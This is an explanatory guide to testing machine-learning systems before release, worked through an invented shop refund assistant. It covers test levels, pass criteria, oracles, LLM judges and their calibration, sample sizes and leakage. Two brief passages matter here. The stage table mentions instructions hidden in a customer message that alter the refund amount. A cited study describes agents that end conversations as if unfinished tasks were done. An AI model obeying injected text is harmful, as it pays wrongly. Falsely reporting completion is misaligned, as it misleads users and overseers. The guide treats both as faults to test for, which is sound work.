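# Testing machine-learning systems before release: unit, integration, stress and user acceptance tests

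## What is tested before release, and in what order

Software testing means finding faults in a program and judging its quality before people depend on it. A machine-learning system is a program in which at least one part, the model, learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Teams first test single functions and data tables, then combinations of parts, then the complete product, and finish by having its future users try it. They use this order mostly because a fault in one function is much easier to find when that function runs alone than when it runs with a dozen other parts.

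Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its users and other stakeholders in the setting where it will operate. Both definitions follow *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the basic syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. A system can pass verification but fail validation, so it is a mistake to assume that a system must succeed once a team has tested every requirement and fixed every defect it found. ISTQB calls this mistake the "absence-of-defects fallacy".

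### An invented example: the refund assistant

An online shop, for example, might want to pay small refunds without involving a clerk. Its refund assistant has three main parts. A language model reads the customer's message and fills in a short record with the order number, the amount claimed and a reason from a fixed list. A fraud classifier, a smaller model trained on the shop's past refunds, then uses that record and the customer's order history to give the request a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious requests. Finally, ordinary code applies the shop's rule. If the claim is for €100 or less and the score is below a threshold, the code calls an outside payment service to refund the customer. Every other request goes to a clerk. The shop receives 2,000 requests a day, and about 40 of them are fraudulent.

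Verifying this system includes checking that a claim for €100 can go through and that a claim for €100.01 reaches a clerk. Validation might reveal a problem that no test of the €100 rule would find, such as most customers with damaged goods wanting a replacement, which the assistant cannot offer.

### Levels and types of test

ISTQB distinguishes five levels of testing by how much of the system is running. Component testing, which most developers call unit testing, examines one small part in isolation. Component integration testing examines how parts of the system work together. System testing covers the whole product and often includes end-to-end tests, which run a task from start to finish. System integration testing covers the connections to outside systems, such as a payment service. Acceptance testing checks whether the product is ready for use, and ideally the intended users carry it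 out; user acceptance testing is one form of it. In sequential projects, a team must usually meet the exit conditions of one level before starting the next, while in iterative projects the levels can overlap.

A test type, by contrast, is defined by the quality being tested, such as correct function, speed, security or ease of use. ISTQB says that testers can apply the main types at every level, with a different focus at each. Stress testing is one type. It puts software under conditions harsher than normal use: heavy load, damaged inputs or deliberate attack. A developer can stress one function of the refund assistant by passing it a message of 50,000 characters. They can stress two connected parts by replacing the payment service with a mock (a stand-in that returns fixed responses) that takes 30 seconds to answer. They can stress the complete product by sending it ten days' requests in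 a single day.

Many teams plan stress testing as a late stage of its own, because only in the complete system can they see how load on one part slows the others. But ISTQB warns that finding a defect in speed, security or reliability late can put a whole project at risk, and recommends starting such tests at the unit level where possible.

### The V-model and the test pyramid

The V-model is a diagram that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. The left arm shows what a team writes before the code, starting with the user requirements and moving down through the system specification, the architecture and the detailed design of each module. The code is at the bottom. The right arm shows the tests in the order the team runs them, moving up from the code. Unit tests check the code against the module design, followed by integration tests against the architecture, system tests against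 the specification and acceptance tests against the user requirements. The team designs each set of tests while it writes the matching document, so it plans the acceptance tests first and runs them last. Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented a V-shaped account of engineering projects in 1991, and software developers treat the model as an extension of the older "waterfall" method, in which one phase follows another. Critics object that when the early phases overrun and the release date stays fixed, less time is left for testing.

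The test pyramid is a guide to how much testing to do at each level, with many unit tests, fewer integration tests and a small number of tests that run through the user interface. *Reframing the Test Pyramid for Digitally Transformed Organizations* (Radziwill and Freeman, 2020) traces the idea to aircraft manufacture, where an engineer named Rouchon used a pyramid in 1990 to plan quality checks on composite structures, from raw material to whole assembly. Mike Cohn's book *Succeeding with Agile* made it widely known among programmers in 2009.

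A common rule of thumb gives 70% of the testing effort to unit tests, 20% to integration tests and 10% to the tests at the top of the pyramid. Unit tests run quickly and show where the fault is, while a failure in a top-level test can leave a developer searching the entire system for its cause. In practice, the proportions are often reversed. Radziwill and Freeman describe an "ice cream cone" of many interface tests and manual checks but few unit tests, which tends to appear when managers pay only for tests that visibly demonstrate the product. The percentages are a poor guide for systems made of many small services, where most of the risk lies in the connections between services and integration tests may reasonably take the largest share of the effort.

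### Where learned behaviour upsets the scheme

Both diagrams depend on somebody having written down what each part should do. Somebody did this for the €100 limit, but the fraud classifier has no such document because training derived its scoring rule from past refunds. The left arm of the V therefore lacks its lowest document. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, describe the difference as one between deduction and induction, because programmers build conventional code deductively, while the logic of a learned part comes from data. A tester can compare the classifier with past cases and some general expectations, but deciding what counts as a right answer is a separate problem.

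A fault can also lie in more places. Marijan and Gotlieb point to errors in training data as well as in code, and in practice the list is longer. Suppose the refund assistant sends far too many honest customers to a clerk. At least five explanations fit:

- **Data:** clerks in earlier years wrongly labelled many late returns as fraud.
- **Training code:** a script dropped the column of past purchases, so loyal customers look like strangers.
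- **Model:** the data and code are sound, but the classifier picked up a false link between gift orders and fraud.
- **Configuration:** the threshold in the settings file is 0.2 where the team meant 0.7.
- **Serving:** the code that runs the model on live requests supplies amounts in cents to a classifier that learned from euros.

In conventional code, a failed unit test usually narrows the search to a few lines. Here the customer sees the same symptom in all five cases, so the team has to examine each possible source separately.

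Marijan and Gotlieb note that when a system contains several models, they affect one another's training and tuning, so improving one need not improve the whole system. The fraud classifier, for example, was trained on records filled in by an older language model. A newer language model may fill in the reason for a claim more accurately and still make the fraud scores worse, because the classifier receives records unlike those it was trained on.

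Radziwill and Freeman conclude from such difficulties that it is often unclear how to divide a machine-learning system into units, and that quality assurance is possible only on the system as a whole. The second claim goes too far, because a tester can unit-test a single model behaviour even though nobody wrote the code behind it. For example, the tester can call the fraud classifier alone with an invented record and check that changing the customer's surname leaves the score unchanged.

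Their proposed remedy is more useful than their diagnosis. It is a test pyramid that covers data, pipelines and models as well as services and interfaces, with unit tests at every layer. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the pyramid empirically. They illustrate it with a 2020 workshop at one insurance company, where staff judged that more tests of data and pipelines would substantially reduce the risk in automated loan processing.

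Two professions also use the word "testing" differently. Marijan and Gotlieb explain that machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate how accurately it predicts. Software testers look for faults in how a system behaves across a range of qualities. Suppose the shop holds out 5,000 labelled past requests from training and the classifier gets 4,950 of them right, for an estimated accuracy of 99%. A tester looking for faults tries an account opened that same day. Its age is 0 days, but the code treats the zero as a missing value and substitutes the average age, so the new account looks established. If the held-out set contains six such requests and the classifier gets them all wrong, they add only 0.12 percentage points of error, too little to notice in the total. Finding the fault, however, doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong overall, so a team needs both kinds of testing.

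"Validation" also has two unrelated meanings. It can mean checking that a system is fit for its purpose, but in machine learning a validation set is a set of examples used to compare and tune models during development.

### The stages in order

The table lists the test stages for the refund assistant. The column "Who or what judges" shows the oracle for each stage. Testers use "oracle" to mean whoever or whatever determines whether an output is right.

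| Stage | What is under test | Question | Who or what judges | A fault it typically catches | A fault it leaves invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of code and data | One function or one data table | Does this part follow its rule? | An exact answer or a written rule | The limit check lets €100.01 through | Two correct parts that use different units |
| Unit tests of the model | The classifier or the language model alone | How often is it right, and where does it fail? | Labels on past cases; rules about how outputs may change | The fraud score changes with the surname | Live requests that differ from past ones |
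| Integration tests | Two or more connected parts | Do the parts work correctly together? | An agreed format and expected values | The language model writes "1.000" for a thousand euros and the code reads one euro | A real payment service that behaves unlike its mock |
| End-to-end tests | The complete assistant, from message to payment | Does the whole task finish correctly? | The final order and payment records | The reply promises a refund that the code never paid | Failures that appear only under load |
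| Stress tests: load and damaged inputs | The assistant and its parts in harsh conditions | Does it keep working, or fail safely? | Limits on delay and errors; payment records | A retry after a delay pays the customer twice | Breakdowns under conditions nobody simulated |
| Stress tests: attack | The assistant facing deliberate misuse | Can someone make it pay wrongly? | Security testers with a list of forbidden outcomes | Instructions hidden in a message change the recorded amount | An attack that nobody tried |
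| User acceptance tests | The assistant in the hands of clerks and customers | Does it do the job they need? | Intended users, or people acting for them | Clerks cannot see why a request reached them | Faults too rare to appear in a few dozen sessions |
| Shadow run | A new version on live requests, with its outputs recorded and not used | What would it decide on real requests? | Comparison with the decisions actually made | Far more requests go to clerks than in earlier tests | How customers react to its decisions |
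| Canary release | The new version, serving a small share of users | Does anything get worse for them? | Live measurements and complaints | More customers write a second time | Losses that surface weeks later |

Later stages catch some of the faults in the last column, but a sufficiently rare fault can pass through all nine.

A team goes through the sequence more than once. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, call a system "locked" if its behaviour stays fixed after release, and they regard an updated version as effectively a new system that needs to be tested again. So if the shop retrains its classifier, last month's results no longer apply to it. They also advise testers to measure a model's performance again inside the complete system, especially when engineers have compressed the model. Because identical inputs may produce different outputs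 from one run to the next, they want test suites large enough to give statistically significant results.

### What current standards call the stages

The general vocabulary of software testing comes largely from ISTQB and from the 29119 series of international standards, which applies to software of any kind. Part 1 of the series (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022, second edition) explains the general concepts, including test levels and types. The requirements are in parts 2, 3 and 4, which cover test processes, documentation and techniques.

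AI testing now has a separate series, 42119. ISO/IEC (2025) is part 2, an overview of testing AI systems published as a technical specification in November 2025. It applies the 29119 series to AI and bases the choice of tests on risk. The rest of the series is less advanced. Part 3, on verification and validation analysis, was a draft in ISO/IEC (2026), and ISO/IEC lists part 8, on systems that generate text, as under development. ISO/IEC (2020), an older technical report on testing AI-based systems issued as part 11 of the 29119 series, is also still in the catalogue, so a team that cites "the ISO guidance" should give the document number.

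Version 2.0 of the ISTQB AI-testing syllabus (Dussa-Zieger and colleagues), released on April 17, 2026, keeps the conventional test levels and adds two: input data testing, which covers both the training data and the data the system receives in use, and ML model testing. The final draft of part 2 from ISO/IEC (2025) covers much the same material under test types instead of levels, with specialist types for data quality and for models. A supplier's statement that it has "completed all test levels" may therefore include tests of the training data under the ISTQB scheme but not under the ISO/IEC one. The ISTQB scheme has no separate level for shadow runs or canary releases. Its closest equivalent is beta testing, a form of acceptance testing.

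## Setting the pass criteria before the tests are run

Before running a test, a team needs a pass criterion, which is the result that counts as good enough, and an oracle, which is a way to judge each output. Requirements rarely supply either. The shop's managers might ask for a refund assistant that understands customers, stops fraud and never pays out too much, but no tester could pass or fail a version on that request alone.

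### Three kinds of criterion

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every case. For the refund assistant, one invariant is that no payment above €100 goes out without a clerk's approval. A single violation fails the version, even if the other 9,999 test requests went perfectly. Invariants suit harms that a good average cannot make up for, and they are easiest to test when a program can search a record, such as the list of payments, for violations. A search that finds none shows only that none happened in those runs.

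Scores that ignore invariants can overstate how well a system performs. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, and counted a completed task as a failure if the agent had broken a procedure. In six sets of results, success rates of 40% to 79% fell to between 9% and 58%.

A rate with a threshold suits errors that the shop can tolerate now and then, such as a wrong reason in the customer's record. The threshold should apply to each slice separately. Suppose the team tests 900 English messages and 100 Polish ones, and the language model picks the right reason in 97% of the English messages but only 70% of the Polish ones. The overall rate is 94.3%, so the version would pass a single threshold of 94% despite its high error rate in Polish.

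The team also has to choose what to measure. Only 40 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests are fraudulent, so a classifier that called every request honest would be right 98% of the time. The team would learn more from the share of fraudulent requests the classifier catches and the share of honest requests it needlessly sends to a clerk. Even with a 5% limit on needless checks, the classifier could send 98 honest requests to a clerk each day.

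The third kind of criterion requires the new version to score no more than a stated margin below the current one. This helps when nobody can say what rate is acceptable but the organization already tolerates the current one. However, if each release may lose up to 3 points, four releases can lose 12 without failing any comparison, so it is sensible to keep an absolute threshold as well.

| What the managers want | Kind of criterion | Criterion in the test plan | Oracle |
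|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay out too much | Invariant | No payment above €100 without a clerk's approval, in any run | Payment records |
| Understand the customer | Rate for each slice | Right reason in at least 94% of messages in each language | Labels from two clerks |
| Stop fraud without bothering honest customers | Two rates | At least 80% of fraudulent requests caught; at most 5% of honest requests sent to a clerk | Labels on past requests |
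| Don't get worse | Comparison | Share of requests handled correctly no more than 3 points below the present version | Order and payment records |

### Why the criteria come first

A team that sets its threshold after seeing the score can nearly always find a reason to pass the system. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one small language model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0% and averaged about 84%. With a pass mark of 85%, four of the ten runs would have passed. At that rate, a team allowed to repeat the test would have a 78% chance of passing within three attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after inspecting the results.

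Other changes seem more reasonable, such as dropping a slice of the test data because its cases seem unrepresentative, or replacing a strict measure with a looser one. Either change may be right, but the person making it already knows whether it will make a pass more likely.

A written plan fixes the test cases, the slices, the number of attempts per case, the oracle, the threshold and what the team will do if the result is inconclusive. Plans are sometimes wrong, for instance when a label is mistaken. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of automated grading, Li (2026) froze the analysis plan before collecting the main data and logged every later change, along with which results were already known at the time. A product team can do the same, and rerun the test on fresh cases if a change affects the verdict.

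### The oracle problem

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Researchers had worked for decades on automating the generation of inputs, which is comparatively easy, but had given much less attention to judging outputs, which became a bottleneck. Outputs are hardest to judge when a program was written to find an answer nobody knew. The fraud classifier comes close to this, because the shop cannot tell for itself which requests are fraudulent, and its labels on past requests are only the clerks' best judgement.

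Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. In general no oracle is both, so testers work with partial oracles, which answer for some inputs or check only some properties. These are often enough because, as *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out, a test doesn't require a full specification of the system, only a verdict on whether it should pass on the version being tested.

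The simplest remedy is to specify an exact answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years, which must return "false" for 1900 because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The check that a claim for €100.01 goes to a clerk also has an exact answer. Exact answers work well when only one output is right, as with the amount in the record but not the wording of a reply.

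With a tolerance, an output passes if it is close enough to the expected value. Machine-learning code needs this because random steps in training and the rounding of decimal numbers can shift results slightly between runs. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers write such checks by specifying how many decimal places must match. It also cites earlier work that found tolerances in up to 25% of the checks in deep-learning libraries. In the refund assistant, a saved request might have scored 0.3127 on the old server and 0.3126 on the new one, a difference that a tolerance of 0.001 accepts. But if the threshold is 0.7, a move from 0.6999 to 0.7001 is also within the tolerance and sends an honest customer to a clerk, so the tester should check the final decision too.

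A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. Barr and colleagues give the example of a function that computes e to the power x. The tester may not know its value at 0.3, but the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. The relation need not be numerical: a web search for "red OR blue" should find at least as many pages as a search for "red". For the refund assistant, a tester can change "€40" to "€80" in a message and check that the amount in the record doubles while the order number and the reason stay the same. This check can miss consistent mistakes, so a language model that gave "damaged goods" as the reason for every message would pass.

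Testers can also compare two implementations. Two programmers might separately write the function that counts a customer's refunds over the past 90 days, and run both versions on 10,000 customers. Every disagreement means that at least one version is wrong, but doesn't show which. If both programmers wrongly counted cancelled refunds, the outputs agree and the comparison misses the error. The previous version of a program can serve as the second implementation, and Barr and colleagues note that regression testing assumes this. The assumption fails where the requirements have changed, because the old output is no longer correct.

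When none of these methods is adequate, people have to judge the outputs. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two clerks who each approved 90% of replies at random would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

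How closely raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and reached an average kappa of 0.80. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated management advice from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.16, partly because nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale. So a clerk should get a narrow question, such as "Does the reply state the amount paid?", rather than a request to rate the reply's helpfulness.

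### Language models as judges

A judge model is a language model that grades another system's outputs against written instructions, called a rubric. It can grade thousands of replies for the price of a few hours of a clerk's time. The method spread after Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong judges matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026).

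On well-defined questions, newer models judge almost as well as people. Han and colleagues gave 54 models the same task as their three experts, and 27 of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model checking for rubric violations agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9%.

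Other results are less favourable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with a held-out human on three benchmarks of summaries, change descriptions and code readability, and the best judges scored below the human overall. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each group's combined ratings were reliable. An agreement figure therefore means little without a description of the people who gave the ratings. If the shop cares about its clerks' standards, it should compare the judge's scores with scores given by clerks.

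The scores also depend on which judge a team picks. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used five judges, one of which gave higher average scores than the other four on every quality it rated. A threshold of 4 out of 5 is therefore easier to reach under some judges than others, and a team that changes its judge has to set the threshold again. Judges are also known to be biased by the order in which they see two answers, the length of the answers, and whether the answers came from a model in the judge's own family (*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, 2026).

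A judge can have high average agreement and still miss the faults that matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied customer-service agents that ended a conversation as if the task were done when it was not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored 0.64 at detecting this, and having the full task description didn't help. For the refund assistant, the payment records show whether the refund was made, so this check doesn't need a judge.

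*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a judge used in a real product, an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, the automatic release gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100, it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The judge model had described many such problems. Over 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But its rubric only had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under tone of voice. The gate did not use the quality scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A better judge model would not have fixed either fault,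 because both were in the criteria.

### Calibrating a judge

Calibration means measuring a judge's errors on cases that people have labelled, and then allowing for those errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The corrected rate is:

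(raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose clerks label 200 randomly chosen replies from the refund assistant without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 180 good and 20 bad. The judge accepts 162 of the good replies and rejects 14 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. It then grades 1,000 more replies and passes 84%. The corrected pass rate is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 90%. A raw pass rate of 66% would be corrected to 60%. Such a judge underrates good systems and overrates bad ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

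The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the judge's error rates come from so few labels. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. The 200 clerk labels alone give the same estimate of 90% with an interval of about 4 points either way, so using the judge made the estimate less precise in this case. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least about 85% accurate to improve on the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried was good enough on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, though a small model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

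The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. It still works if the new version gives more good replies than the old one did, but fails if the new version's bad replies are more convincing. Suppose the judge now rejects only 60% of bad replies, and the true pass rate is 80%. The raw pass rate is also 80%, but correcting it with the old error rates raises it to 83%.

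Li had judges assess 35 coding agents on 250 software problems whose solutions could also be checked by running tests, and compared 20 pairs of successive versions. In 32 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. The judges wrongly accepted more of the failed solutions from more capable agents. Correcting the comparisons with the older version's error rates increased their average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

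Averaging several judges may not help either. *GAUGE* (2026) tested judges on pairs of customer-service agents of nearly equal quality. The best judge preferred the wrong agent in 31% of pairs, and an average over four judges had the same error rate because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The error rate fell to about 15% when pairs with scores too close to separate were left unranked.

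For a release decision, clerks should label outputs from both versions on the same requests, which Li calls a paired audit. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's interval by only 5%, so nearly all the precision came from the human labels. The judge remains useful for finding suspicious cases among thousands. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) gives its judge a similarly limited role. Ordinary code determines whether an agent passed, and the judge only helps to diagnose why. When the judge decides that the agent followed a rule, it must quote the passage in the agent's files that proves it, and a program discards the verdict if the quotation isn't there.

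### How many cases a comparison needs

A measured rate differs from the true rate because the test cases are only a sample. If a system has a true success rate p and the team tests it on n independent cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is:

sqrt(p(1−p)/n)

For a rate of 84% measured on 500 cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 points either way. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases.

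Comparing two versions takes more cases because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the present refund assistant handles 84% of requests correctly and the new one has fallen to 81%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random set of requests, the number needed per version is:

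(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.03² ≈ 2,500

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. (It is a coincidence that the second looks like the success rate.)

Running both versions on the same requests is much cheaper. Most requests are easy or hard for both, and those say nothing about which version is better. Only the disagreements matter. If the versions disagree on 10% of requests, a 3-point fall means that the old version alone is right on 6.5% and the new one alone on 3.5%. The number of requests needed is now:

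(1.96 × sqrt(0.10) + 0.84 × sqrt(0.10 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 870

If the versions disagreed on 20% of requests, the team would need about 1,740 requests, so it should first estimate the disagreement in a small trial. Pairing also avoided false alarms in Arnob's ten identical runs. A rule that treated any gap of 3 points as a real change raised a false alarm in 10 of the 45 possible comparisons, while a paired test raised none.

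A test can find no significant difference between two versions even when the new one is worse. With 500 separate requests per version, a real fall from 84% to 81% would produce a significant result only about 24% of the time. It is safer to pass the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above −3 percentage points. If both versions are tested on the same 870 requests and disagree on 10% of them, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one has about an 80% chance of passing. If the interval includes both −3 and 0, the result is inconclusive and the team needs more cases.

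### When the same input gives different outputs

A language model's output varies from run to run, partly by design. The model usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

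Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs on 500 software problems. They tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

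More recent agents also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each and found standard deviations between runs of 0.6 to 3.9 points, although the ranking barely changed. Variation on a single task can be larger than the differences a team wants to measure. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) had coding agents improve one flight-delay predictor, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. Results varied more between identical runs than between the pairings' averages, and comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

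Repeated attempts reduce this kind of noise, but ten attempts at each of 500 requests are not equivalent to 5,000 independent cases. If the assistant always succeeds on 84% of the requests and always fails on the rest, the repeats add no information. If it has an 84% chance of success on every request, each repeat is as informative as a new request. Real systems are between these extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

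The criterion should also say whether the system must succeed on average or every time. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An average may be enough for a customer who asks for one refund a year, but a shop that repeats a task every day needs something closer to a run of successes. The calculation only works if every attempt has the same chance of success. If 90% of requests always succeed and 10% always fail, 90% will still succeed eight times out of eight. Bjarnason and colleagues found one agent that solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1% five times in a row.

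The plan should state how many times to run each case and how to combine the results. For a rate, the team averages the attempts within each case and calculates the standard error using the number of cases, not the number of attempts. An invariant fails if any attempt breaks it. When comparing two versions, the team should run both over the same period, because the company hosting a model may change its servers without notice.

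### Testing many slices at once

Setting a separate threshold for each slice makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 20 independent slices for a change, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Teams that see false alarms at most releases soon learn to ignore them.

One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of slices and test each at 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each slice then needs about 1.9 times as many cases for the same power. Another solution, which often takes fewer cases, is to test every slice at the 5% level and use fresh cases to retest any that fail. A false alarm then has to occur twice in the same slice, and the chance of that happening in any of the 20 slices is about 5%.

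Small slices may never have enough cases to detect a 3-point fall. With about 140 Polish messages per version, the shop has an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 84% to 70%, but it will miss most smaller ones. The plan should state the smallest fall the test can detect in each slice, so that nobody later treats a pass on 140 messages as proof that Polish customers are served as well as before.

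## Unit tests of code, data and the trained model

A team can unit-test the refund assistant's code, the table of past refunds used to train its fraud classifier, and its trained models. It makes sense to test them in that order because a fault in the code or data can invalidate any later measurement of a model.

### Code

Much of the code in a machine-learning system turns raw records into features, the values that a model takes as input. One function in the refund assistant calculates the age of a customer's account in days. It must return 0 for an account opened today and a "missing" marker for a record without an opening date. A test with two invented customers, one for each case, runs in milliseconds and catches any confusion between the two values, the fault that made new accounts look established.

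Teams often skip such tests because the code looks simple. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google describe a team that discovered that the thousand-line file creating its model's inputs was completely untested. They warn that bugs in such code can be almost impossible to detect once they affect both training and test data. A model trained on the wrong values then scores well on test data that contains the same errors.

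The loss function also needs a test. It measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss is −ln(score) for a fraudulent request and −ln(1 − score) for an honest one. Because only 2% of requests are fraudulent, the team might multiply their loss by 49 so that both groups have the same total weight. If a programmer multiplies the loss on the honest requests by mistake, training still runs but produces a poor classifier.

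A tester can calculate the correct loss by hand for two requests, but some pairs of requests don't reveal swapped class weights. If a fraudulent request is scored 0.9 and an honest one 0.1, the total is 5.27 whether or not the weights are swapped. If the honest request is scored 0.4 instead, the correct total is 5.67 and the total with swapped weights is 25.14.

Training the whole classifier may take hours, which is too slow for a test that programmers run after every change. Breck and colleagues found that a much smaller test catches many common mistakes in the use of machine-learning libraries. It generates random inputs and runs one step of gradient descent, which slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. A tester can also run a few more steps and check that the loss falls, or train the model on one small batch until it has memorised the answers.

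For the fraud classifier, the batch might contain 32 past requests, half of them fraudulent. An untrained classifier that scores every request 0.5 has an average unweighted loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. After a few hundred steps the loss should be close to 0. If it stays near 0.69, something is preventing the classifier from learning, such as a layer that the training code never updates. But the check is a poor test of the data, because a classifier can memorise 32 wrong labels as easily as 32 right ones. It passes even if a script has attached the labels to the wrong requests.

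Breck and colleagues advise against "golden tests", which train a model partway and compare the result with a stored one. Harmless changes break these tests, a failure gives little hint of its cause, and programmers are tempted to replace the stored result without investigating.

### Data

A schema is a list of rules for a data table, which a program can check each time the table changes. For the refund assistant's training data it might look like this:

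| Column | Rule | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Present, and matches an order in the shop's records | An export cut off the last digit |
| Amount claimed | Above 0 and no more than the price of the order | A claim in cents beside a price in euros |
| Reason | One of the values on the fixed list | A clerk typed a reason by hand |
| Account age | 0 days or more; missing in at most 1% of rows | A transfer between databases lost the opening dates |
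| Label | "Fraud" or "honest"; never missing | Cases still under investigation |

Besides rules for single rows, the schema should set limits for whole columns, such as the median amount and the share of each reason, because some errors leave every row valid. For example, if a script converts both the claim and the price to cents, every row still passes the single-row rules, but the median claim jumps from 35 to 3,500. The share of missing values also needs a limit for each customer group, because an overall share of 1% could include every customer who bought as a guest.

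Breck and colleagues recommend writing down some expectations before looking at the data, because people who start from the data tend to accept whatever they find as normal. They also suggest checking live inputs against the same schema after release, with alert limits loose enough that staff don't learn to ignore the alerts.

Duplicates need their own rule. A customer who presses "send" twice creates two rows, so the classifier gives that case double weight. Comparing whole rows finds exact copies but misses the second message if its timestamp differs by a few seconds. A better rule flags two claims on the same order within an hour. It will also flag some legitimate claims from customers who returned two items separately, so a person should check a sample before a script deletes anything.

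A schema cannot detect a wrong label, because "fraud" is a valid value even on an honest request. To find late returns that clerks mislabelled as fraud, the shop could have a second clerk label 200 random rows without seeing the original labels. If many of the new labels differ from the originals, the team should correct the labels before it trains another classifier.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns from cases that the team later scores it on, or from information that it will not have after release. Either kind of leakage makes the held-out score too high.

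Suppose the team splits its past refunds at random. The held-out set of 5,000 requests contains 100 fraudulent ones, and 40 of those come from people whose other fraudulent requests are in the training data. The classifier catches 39 of these 40 but only 43 of the other 60. Its overall rate of 82% meets the 80% criterion, but it catches only 72% of fraud by people who are not in the training data.

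Putting all of a customer's requests on the same side of the split removes this overlap. It can also make the estimate too low, because some fraudsters come back and the live classifier will have learned from their earlier requests. A split by date is usually closer to real use. The team trains on January to September and holds out October to December, which leaves about as many returning fraudsters in the held-out set as the shop would meet in practice. A unit test can confirm that every training request is older than every held-out one and that no order appears on both sides.

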